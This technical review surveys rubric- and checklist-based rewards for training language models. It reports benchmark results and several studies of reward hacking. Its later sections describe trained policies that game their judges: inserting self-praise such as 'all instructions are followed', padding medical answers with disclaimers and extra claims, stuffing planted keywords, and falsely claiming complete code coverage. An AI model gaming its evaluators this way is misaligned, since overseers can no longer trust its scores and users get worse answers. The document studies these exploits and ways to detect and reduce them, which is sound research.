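| Judge, four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

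Training on checklists improved the policy on all four benchmarks, while training on the judge's overall score made it worse on all of them. Training on the four fixed qualities gave results between the two on three of the benchmarks, which suggests that dividing up the judgment helps somewhat and that writing a list for each instruction helps more.

RLCF and the plain judge differed in more than the checklist, though. RLCF takes 25 scores for every item, so it does several times as much grading per response, and it checks some items with programs. The programs don't explain the whole gain, because a policy trained without them still met every constraint on FollowBench 73.8% of the time, compared with 70.3% for one trained with the plain judge.

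The researchers' examples suggest one reason the plain judge did so badly. It scored the garbled Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" at 100, the same as a correct one, and DPO can't learn a preference between tied responses. A checklist may therefore help by making the judge check responses closely enough to tell them apart, even if it doesn't improve how the judge interprets the instruction.

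The table only partly supports the paper's title. ArmoRM comes within 0.6 points of the checklists on InFoBench, and Skywork beats them on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. When AlpacaEval is adjusted for length, the policy trained with checklists scores 37.1, less than a point above its score before training and below the policies trained with either reward model. The checklists' clearest advantage is on IFEval and FollowBench, which test explicit constraints. Training with either reward model lowered the policy's scores on those benchmarks.

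The gains also depend on the starting model. When Viswanathan and colleagues started from the version of Qwen2.5-7B without post-training, RLCF raised the InFoBench score from 74.8 to 80.5 but left Arena-Hard almost unchanged (19.6 to 19.4).

The checklists also missed requirements the instructions didn't state. On the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer ranks the better of two responses higher, checklist scoring was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Someone asking for dangerous help doesn't include "refuse if this is dangerous" in the request, so a checklist drawn from the request is likely to leave it out. The researchers say they did not design RLCF to replace safety training.

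### Adding up the marks or reading the whole list

In the conference version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues report that training with their best rubric method gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, over training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings. An early version of the paper reported gains of 28% and 13%. In that version, the policy trained on plain ratings scored 24.9% on HealthBench, and the best rubric-trained policy scored 31.9%.

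That policy learned from implicit aggregation. Explicit aggregation did worse, with fixed weights of 1.0 for Essential items, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.8 for Pitfall. These are the early version's scores, in per cent:

| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain rating | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Four generic items, summed | 24.7 | 34.9 |
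| o3-mini's rubrics, summed | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o's rubrics, summed | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| o3-mini's rubrics, one score | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o's rubrics, one score | 31.9 | 36.6 |

Summing the marks on o3-mini's rubrics barely beat the plain rating on HealthBench, and on GPQA summing did worse than the plain rating with both sets of rubrics. The standard deviation between GPQA runs is up to 5 points, so small differences there mean little. But giving one score for the whole list beat summing on both tests, with both sets of rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge balances the items for each prompt better than fixed weights do.

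The second row weakens the headline comparison, because the judge with a reference answer and no rubric did almost as well as the best rubric method. The rubric writers had also seen the reference answers, while the judge giving plain ratings had not. Much of the gain may therefore come from information in the reference answers, which the judge could have used without a rubric.

The weights added little when the judge gave a single score. In a later test on other medical prompts, the score was 38.8% without the importance labels and 37.2% with them. Either the judge could infer which items mattered without the labels, or the labels had little effect on its scoring.

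Rubrics also helped the weakest judge most. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the policy scored 22.0% when trained on plain ratings and 26.7% when trained with rubrics. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 24.9% and 25.0%.

Implicit aggregation also did well in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, so its advantage over summing doesn't rest on one set of experiments. But it leaves to the judge some of the interpretation that the rubric was meant to settle. For the landlord's email, the judge would see both "under 100 words" and "friendly" and weigh a breach of one against a breach of the other. The good 130-word email could then score well despite a badly chosen limit, but the developer would have no separate marks to inspect when a score looks wrong.

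### Training the writer and the judge as well

RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning), a method from Meta, trains the rubric writer and the judge before it trains the policy. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) started all three from Llama 4 Maverick.

They trained the rubric writer on several thousand rubrics by human experts. They then tested it on other prompts, using a language model to match its rubric items by meaning with the experts' items. They scored the matches with F1, which combines precision, the share of the rubric writer's items that the experts also wrote, and recall, the share of the experts' items that the rubric writer also wrote. Training raised F1 from 0.639 to 0.790. If precision and recall were equal, about one in five of the trained rubric writer's items would have no match among the experts' items, and the same share of the experts' items would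 have no match among its items.

To train the judge, experts marked responses item by item and gave their reasons. The judge first learned to imitate these evaluations on about 5,000 prompts. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, where the reward was the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. Its F1 against human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723.

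He, Li and colleagues then trained the policy on human-written prompts with model-written rubrics and an all-or-nothing reward. They added two fixed items to every rubric to block exploits they had seen in early runs.

The main test was AdvancedIF, a benchmark of 1,645 prompts in three categories: complex single requests, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and standing instructions in a system prompt. The expert who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric. A response counts as a success only if o3-mini judges that it meets every rubric item.

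| Test | Before RIFL | After RIFL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvancedIF, complex requests | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvancedIF, carried-over instructions | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| AdvancedIF average | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The gains on AdvancedIF are substantial for a model that had already been through post-training. They are also some of the better evidence that training on model-written rubrics can bring a policy closer to what a prompt's author meant, because the experts who wrote AdvancedIF's prompts also wrote its rubrics. The evidence is indirect, since the benchmark covers only what those experts put in their rubrics, and they deliberately avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions.

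### Why strict rewards can work

He, Li and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of items satisfied, which gave an AdvancedIF average of 53.6, and an equal mix of this and the all-or-nothing reward. They report 55.7 for the mix, but its scores in the three categories average 52.8, which would put it last. The share-based policy scored 49.8 on complex requests, well below the untrained model, and 64.4 on carried-over instructions, well above every other version, so these two figures may have been swapped. The all-or-nothing policy also had an advantage because it was tested with the same all-or-nothing rule used in its training.

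Other experiments favour the all-or-nothing reward less decisively. *Rubrics to Tokens* compares it with the share-based reward on four benchmarks, using three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The all-or-nothing reward produced the better main benchmark score in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The gaps were largest for Llama 3.2 3B, whose training became unstable with the share-based reward. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each reward did better on two benchmarks, by small margins.

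The success of the strict reward is surprising, because a single wrong verdict can deny a perfect response the reward. Suppose a list has eight items and the judge marks each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. A perfect response then earns the reward with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A response that fails one item earns it only if the judge misses that failure and marks the other seven correctly, which has probability 0.05 × 0.95⁷, or about 3.5%. The judge's errors therefore often withhold the reward from perfect responses but rarely give it to flawed ones. This is the better kind of error if, as Viswanathan and colleagues argue, false positives do the most damage in training. However, the strict reward doesn't protect against an item that is itself wrong.

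### Results on tests that are not lists

InFoBench, HealthBench, MultiChallenge and AdvancedIF all grade responses against lists of criteria. A policy trained to satisfy such lists should score higher on these benchmarks, even if its responses don't improve in other ways. The skill is useful, since people do give instructions with several constraints and want all of them met. But two lists for the same conversation can give opposite results, as the two HealthBench scores in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* show.

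IFEval is slightly different because programs grade it, so a policy can't gain by appealing to a judge's tastes. RLCF gained 1.3 points on it, and RIFL gained 0.1 from a starting score of 89.9. IFEval's constraints are still explicit and countable, so they would not include the landlord's "short".

Results are mixed on multiple-choice exams, which are further from the training task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training with summed rubrics raised GPQA scores from 41.1% to 44.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 42.9% to 49.8% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The medical versions didn't improve on MedQA, a medical exam. The smaller model fell from 65.2% to 62.6%, and the larger went from 69.0% to 68.9%. Rubric training evidently doesn't add much medical knowledge.

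Overall preferences come closer to measuring whether a response is what someone wanted. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, training on RLCF's checklists beat training on the same judge's overall scores by 3.6 and 7.4 points, so checklists can outperform a plain judge even on tests that aren't made of checklists. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) likewise reports that training on human-written rubrics beat training on a judge's plain scores on every benchmark, including reasoning tests. But its rubric-trained model scored lower than the untrained model on the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval, at 26.9% against 28.2%.

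Whether judges prefer the trained model depends heavily on the subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models compared responses from before and after training without seeing a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In writing, both preferred the trained model in almost every pair. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, a gap that reflects differences between the judges more than the effect of training.

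Evidence from human preferences is scarcer. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts compared research plans from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after rubric training. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of annotations. Where they were unanimous, they preferred the trained model's plan in 31 comparisons and the original model's in 2. They also judged that the trained model's plans satisfied 79.8% of the rubric items, compared with 73.8% for the original's. This is the most direct evidence that training on a rubric can produce work that people prefer as a whole. However, the experts assessed the rubric items in the same study, so the rubrics may have influenced what they looked for in a plan.

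## How a trained model exploits judge errors and missing items

A policy in training keeps habits that earn marks, even if they don't help the person who gave the instruction. Two of the teams that trained on checklists noticed this early. Some RLCF policies wrote overviews instead of answers. Viswanathan and colleagues took this as a sign of reward hacking, so they put the same general question in every RLCF checklist. An earlier project dealt with a similar problem by giving its reward model three hand-picked instructions in every case.

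He and colleagues at Meta found that early RIFL policies added lines such as "all instructions are followed" to their responses, which misled the judge into giving a high reward. They added two rubric items that require the response to be free of "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation" and its last sentence to be complete. They write that these items "fully address this issue in our experiments", though they base this on reading sample responses, not on counting how often the problem occurred.

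In one sample, a teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. A policy trained without the extra items followed each joke with a note on which requirements it met, revised one joke, printed the whole set twice more, and began printing it again. A policy trained with the items wrote five jokes and stopped.

Training the judge also helped. Another prompt asks for a child's party invitation with only five exclamation marks. With an off-the-shelf judge, the policy learned to write the invitation, count its exclamation marks and rewrite the whole thing repeatedly. With RIFL's own trained judge, it wrote one tidy invitation without the visible cheating, but used ten exclamation marks, so it still hadn't followed the instruction.

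An exploit can rely on rating error or on item-sampling error. A judge makes a rating error if it marks the landlord's email as short because the email ends with "This message is short and friendly". Item-sampling error occurs when the list leaves out something that matters. For example, an email with a page of plumbing advice might deserve every mark on a list that has no item against padding.

### Credit that a stronger panel rejects

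Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated judge errors from missing rubric items by marking the same responses twice in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using model-written rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection. One judge supplied the reward, while a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked responses only for evaluation. Both used the same items and weights, so any gap between the two scores came from the marking.

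Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the policy answer 300 held-out prompts in each subject. For an item of weight *w*, let *n* be 1 if the training judge passes it now but failed it at the previous checkpoint, and let *u* be 1 if all three panel members fail it. The exploitation rate is

*E* = Σ *w* *n* *u* / Σ *w* *n*,

summed over every item of every prompt. Suppose the judge newly credits the landlord's email for giving the day and hours (weight 5) and for being short (weight 3), and the whole panel rejects only the second credit. Then *E* is 3/8, or 37.5%.

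The experiment used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. The middle columns of this table compare each judge's grades with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's responses.

| Training judge and subject | Agreement with panel (%) | Items wrongly passed (%) | Exploitation rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 39, rising to 65 |
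| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 15–21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 19–28, no upward trend |

In medicine, GPT-4o-mini, the judge, wrongly passed about one item in ten before training. By the end, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the new credit it gave. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points. Because the judge never changed, the rise came from policies learning to produce more of the responses it had always graded too generously, not from drift in how it interpreted the items.

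Some of the rise may occur because the policy uses up the real improvements available to it, so mistakes make up a larger share of the new credit even if it exploits the judge no more than before. But that wouldn't make the answers worse, and they did get worse late in the medical run, where the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, still well above where it started. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score.

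Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they count a credit as wrong only if every panel member rejects it. But the panel can also be wrong. On about 3,200 expert-marked items per subject, the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched the experts about as well as the panel members did (all scored between 79 and 82 on a measure where 100 is perfect), and requiring the panel to be unanimous didn't improve the match. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The case against the weak judge is therefore solid, but some of the credit that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may have been correct.

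### Half-met items and loose matches

For each of the 53,447 credits that the panel had rejected, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence on why the judge had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three groups:

| Kind of error | Share (%) | Commonest form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partly met item | 36.0 | The item has two parts and the response meets one (32.9) |
| Implied content treated as stated | 34.6 | The judge infers a claim that the response never makes (17.9) |
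| Loose match | 29.4 | The response is on the right topic but lacks the specific claim (21.1) |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policies evidently produced more of what the judge already wrongly accepted, rather than developing new ways to exploit it.

Splitting items into atomic ones could reduce errors, since the most common error concerns two-part items, but a rough calculation suggests that even at best about half of the newly credited weight would still be wrong. At the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about 65 of every 100 points of newly credited weight were wrong. If splitting items removed every error in the first group, 41.6 of the remaining 76.6 points would be wrong, or 54%. The second group includes cases where a response makes a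 claim without the reason that the item also requires, which account for 16.6% of all the errors. Splitting these items as well would bring the rate down to about 47%.

Splitting an item would also change the policy's reward. Suppose "gives the day and hours", with weight 5, becomes two items worth 2.5 each. An email that gives only the day now correctly earns 2.5. Before the split, it would have earned 5 from a judge that missed the omission and zero from one that noticed it. Some items can't be split. In one of the paper's examples, the item required an explicit distinction between two categories, and two separate statements about the categories wouldn't necessarily make that distinction.

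Marking each item in a separate call might help less than splitting items into atomic ones. The judges in these runs marked all the items in one call, and their most common error was to pass an item with a part missing, even though their prompt told them to fail it. When the researchers marked the experts' medical items one at a time, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points. But those responses came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained on these judges' scores. Joint marking tends to make weak judges lenient, so separate calls could matter more once a policy learns to exploit that leniency.

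*MetaRubric* (2026) reports another test, this time of the second group of errors, in which a mark could remain after researchers deleted the content that had earned it. Such an error can make training favour the worse response. Say two emails score 0.8 and 0.7, so GRPO favours the first. If 0.2 of the first email's score was for hours it never gave, its correct score is 0.6, and GRPO should have favoured the second.

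### Higher marks for worse answers

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the marks were mostly right by the panel's standard, so the researchers could test whether a well-marked rubric leads to better answers. The panel of three models compared the trained medical policy with the untrained model on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

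The ratings the panel gave without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost ground:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and by 0.95 points with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The best of the four runs, science with the stronger judge, won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model.

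The judges still had criteria when they graded without the rubric. Under their prompt, they had to score each quality in the table, two of which penalise padding, and rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The score for factual correctness depended on the number of false claims, so a longer answer with the same error rate would score lower. A different prompt might well have produced a smaller reversal.

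That prompt is unlikely to be the only cause of the reversal, though. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used different policies and judges, and judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. One of its trained policies answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the referral shouldn't be buried in verbose text.

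The size of the effect depends on the prompts. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested the same trained policy on HealthBench's prompts, its answers were 1.7 times as long as the untrained model's, compared with nearly three times as long on RubricHub's prompts. The overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the panel preferred the untrained model in 57% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

### Paying for what a response contains

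Mahmoud and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded including things. They had a model classify 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a stated fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 8.6% depended on the absence of a fault, such as a false statement or an invented requirement. Some imbalance is natural, because it is much easier to list what the landlord's email should contain than everything it should leave out.

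During training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the presence items to 42.5%, while its score on the absence items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The first change raised the reward by about 13.4 points, and the second lowered it by less than 0.2. Even if the policy had failed every absence item, it would have lost only 4.4 points, about a third of what it had gained. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor, which a policy can add to any medical answer.

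This evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges. When the researchers compared the same prompt at different stages of training, answers that satisfied more presence items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to presence items (−0.01), so the policy apparently made more false claims because it made more claims overall. The researchers trained each version only once, and only models judged the trained policies, so they can't rule out errors that the judges share.

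*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers more direct evidence about the incentive. Its researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed, using rubrics from the same collection. Naming one more specific item, without analyzing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by +0.3, and deleting the most important advice changed it by −0.9. A paraphrase that kept the meaning moved it by about one point, so the effects of the needless test and the deleted advice are no bigger than noise. A policy could therefore drop its main recommendation, mention an extra drug or symptom, and get a higher reward.

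To test the explanation by changing the reward, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, used the same medical rubrics and the same starting model. Their method, FORK, treats the usual weighted share of items as recall, *R*, and adds a measure of precision, *P*. A model splits the response into units of about a sentence each. A unit counts if it is factually correct and contributes enough to some rubric item, and *P* is the share of units that count. If several sentences address one item, they divide the credit for it, so repetition lowers *P*. The reward is

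*r* = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*),

where β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. With β = 1, an answer with *R* = 0.8 and *P* = 0.4 earns 0.53. If padding raises *R* to 0.85 but cuts *P* to 0.25, the reward drops to 0.39. Under the usual reward, the padding would have paid.

With the usual reward, the trained policy beat the untrained model in 10.6% of comparisons made without the rubric. With FORK it won 68.0%, while satisfying a similar share of the items in much shorter answers. On HealthBench, its win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. This is the best evidence so far that the missing penalties are to blame. However, FORK penalises padding and errors, which are also the faults singled out in the judges' prompt, taken from the earlier study. Ryu and colleagues report that judges given other prompts also preferred FORK's answers to the untrained model's.

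FORK can make misread instructions a bigger problem because it uses the rubric to decide whether a sentence is necessary. If the rubric for the landlord's email has no item for a number to call, a sentence giving one wouldn't affect the usual reward, but FORK would count it as waste and so train the model to leave it out.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell which of a judge's preferences the policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a bias of their own. In their environment, CHERRL, the reward is

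*r* = *s* + 0.5*b*,

where *s* is an ordinary judge's rubric score and *b* is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature, and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a fixed format, a tone marked by blessing phrases, and praise of the response itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with one feature at a time on two datasets, HealthBench and a set of general instructions called VerInstruct.

In six of the eight runs, the policy found the feature, and the reward kept rising while *s* stalled or fell. One policy stuffed its responses with the word "empower". The policy did not find the feature in the other two runs, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, and the researchers think this is because it was too rare in those responses.

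The researchers date the start of hacking to the step where the gap between *r* and *s* and the feature's frequency among top-scoring responses both pass set thresholds. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps by dividing the odds that a successful response had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did.

| Dataset and feature | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
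| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Policies were slower to find features that tended to accompany poor responses. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that short trials can miss the problem. A developer who stopped either self-praise run at step 400 would have seen nothing wrong. Once a feature began to spread, its frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in every run except the one on format.

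Self-praise, an exploit that had also appeared during RIFL's development, did the most harm. The self-praising policy scored 36.1% on HealthBench, compared with 42.8% before training and 47.4% after training without the added bias. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the corresponding scores were 23.7%, 31.7% and 33.3%. The problem didn't show up on Arena-Hard, where the self-praising policy from the VerInstruct run scored 10.5, slightly above the model before training, perhaps because Arena-Hard's judge has a similar bias.

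CHERRL shows what a policy does when its judge is biased, but not how often real rubric judges are biased. The bonus is large, equal to the researchers' threshold score for a successful response, though policies found the features in the same order when the researchers varied its size. They added the bonus to the total score rather than to the marks for particular items, so the experiment can't show whether a judge answering narrow questions would have resisted the bias.

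### Leaving out items at random

A fixed list gives the policy a fixed target. Many items in RubricHub are templates, such as "well-organized", that recur across prompts, so a habit that satisfies one earns credit on almost every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves a new random share of each rubric's items out of the reward at every step, always keeping at least three. All responses to a prompt face the same items in that step, so their scores remain comparable.

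Three sizes of Qwen3 model were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked their answers to questions from two other sources, ResearchQA and the hard part of HealthBench. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The next table gives Sonnet's scores, averaged over steps 400–600.

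| Model size and test | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains on ResearchQA appear at every model size. For the largest model, the share of items that GPT-4o-mini passed and Sonnet rejected also fell, from 37.3% to 29.5%. The one policy trained with 60% of the items left out did slightly worse than one trained with no dropout.

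The medical gains are less certain. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50% dropout. The second run averaged 23.1%, no better than the policy without dropout, so the largest medical gain in the table didn't repeat.

A variant called Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and leaves out each group as a unit. If two items say nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out independently, both are left out only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and rewards the same habit. Treating them as one block leaves both out half the time. Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons, although the 2.8 comes from a comparison with that weaker second run.

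Dropout mostly slows the decline and does little to raise the peak. On ResearchQA, the largest policy reached 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with 50% dropout, both near step 200. By step 600, the scores had fallen to about 46% and 53%. Stopping at the peak would have helped much more than dropout, but the peak isn't visible in the training reward, and running a strong judge throughout training is expensive.

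Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten responses per prompt, and compare how probable the policy finds each response with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it).

The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, what the policy writes without seeing the rubric becomes similar to what it would write if shown the rubric. Within each of the four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

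In a check of this measure, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on medical questions when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. No tested checkpoint from the GPT-4o-mini run scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The model could evidently write most of what the rubrics required, but it didn't interpret the questions as requiring it. The model may have misjudged the questions, or the rubrics may have included items the questions didn't call for.

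The gap doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because it measures closeness to the rubric. The dropout results have a similar limit. Sonnet also marked those answers against rubrics, so its scores don't show whether a judge without one would have preferred them. Dropout also can't supply items missing from a rubric, because it randomly selects from the items already there.

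## How much depends on who writes the rubric

If itemised grading moves the misreading of instructions from the judge to the rubric writer, changing the writer should change the verdicts even when the judge stays the same. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of responses. Each pair answered the same instruction, and people had already chosen the better response. Seven language models then tried to pick that response with no rubric, with a rubric the model had written from the instruction, and with a rubric from human annotators. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

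| Judge | Human rubric | Own rubric | Gap between rubrics | No rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 27.3 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 27.1 | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 24.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 28.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 40.2 |

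Random guessing would score 50%. Six of the seven judges gained between 1.6 and 6.5 points from their own rubrics, while DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19. Human-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points for every judge. They also brought six of the seven judges to within three points of one another, so among strong judges the choice of model mattered much less than the choice of rubric.

More computation didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled four rubrics and 46.8% when it sampled 32, and its score fell slightly when it revised its rubric. Gemini 3 Flash's score barely changed in either test. But Gemini scored 75.4% with only two items drawn at random from each human rubric, well above its best score with its own rubrics.

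A smaller experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the judge more directly. On 100 of the pairs, two people judged which response was better, first with a human-written rubric and then with one written by Gemini, and Gemini did the same. People were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's, while Gemini was right 83% and 54% of the time. Changing who wrote the rubric moved accuracy by about 30 points, while changing who applied it moved accuracy by 7 to 9.

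The gap was smallest where the instruction stated its requirements. With DeepSeek judging, human rubrics added 8 points on the pairs that tested instruction following, 18 on general chat, 34 each on science and code, and 64 on safety. With Gemini 3 Flash judging, the gap was also smallest for instruction following, at 11 points, and largest for safety, at 66. Generated rubrics for harmful requests tended to check whether the response supplied what the user wanted, whereas human rubrics required a refusal. Part of the safety gap may come from missing information, because whether to refuse depends on a developer's policy as well as the user's words, and the models writing rubrics had only the instruction, while the annotators evidently had such a policy in mind.

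### A request for all the cases

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for generic Java code to convert SQL queries into MongoDB queries and "to handle all the cases". SQL is a language for databases made of tables, and MongoDB stores its data as documents, so no short program will translate every query. The human-written rubric requires the response to acknowledge that covering all cases is unrealistic, define which queries it supports, and implement those.

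The model-written rubric treats "all the cases" as a requirement. It also requires a particular parsing library and code structure, neither of which the user mentioned. Response A converts some queries by matching text patterns and claims to handle everything. Response B explains that full coverage isn't feasible and offers working code for a stated subset. The judge accepts B and rejects A under the human rubric, but does the reverse under the model-written one. A policy trained on the verdicts from the model-written rubric would learn to claim completeness, because admitting the limits of its code would lower its score.

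Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to the rubric, but the judge contributed to it. Neither response handles all cases, so a judge that marked completeness accurately would have failed both. B lost its mark because of a bad item, while A gained one because the judge accepted its claim. The rubric made the judge's mistake easier because it had no item about whether the response described its own limits correctly.

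Judges can still make mistakes when they have a good rubric. In another case built on the same request, a judge with a human rubric chose a response whose conversion logic consisted only of comments, on the grounds that the code compiled. In other cases, judges noted that a response failed an essential item, then preferred it for its clearer explanation. Such errors help explain why accuracy levels off at about 85% with human rubrics.

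The human rubrics also contain choices that a reasonable person could dispute. One user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the rate and forbids calculating with a guessed one. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it passes a response that assumes 3% and fails one that only asks. Inventing a rate without saying so is clearly bad, but many users would be happy with an example at 3%, labelled as an assumption, and an invitation to supply the real figure. That response would also fail the human rubric, although nothing in the question rules it out.

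### Pairs chosen to mislead

The researchers selected the pairs for difficulty. A pair could qualify if the worse response was better formatted, more confident in tone, or at least one and a half times as long as the better one. It could also qualify if judge models made at least two reasoning errors when evaluating it. This selection explains why some judges did worse than chance, and it means the scores don't show how often generated rubrics fail on ordinary prompts. Model-written checklists did much better in Zhou and Tan's comparison, which used a different set of pairs.

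Hard pairs still matter for training, because a policy that exploits gaps in the rubric produces responses that look better than they are. The padded medical answers that won when graded with the rubric and lost when graded without it would fit the selection rule well. A generated rubric that does well on ordinary pairs could therefore become less reliable as training goes on.

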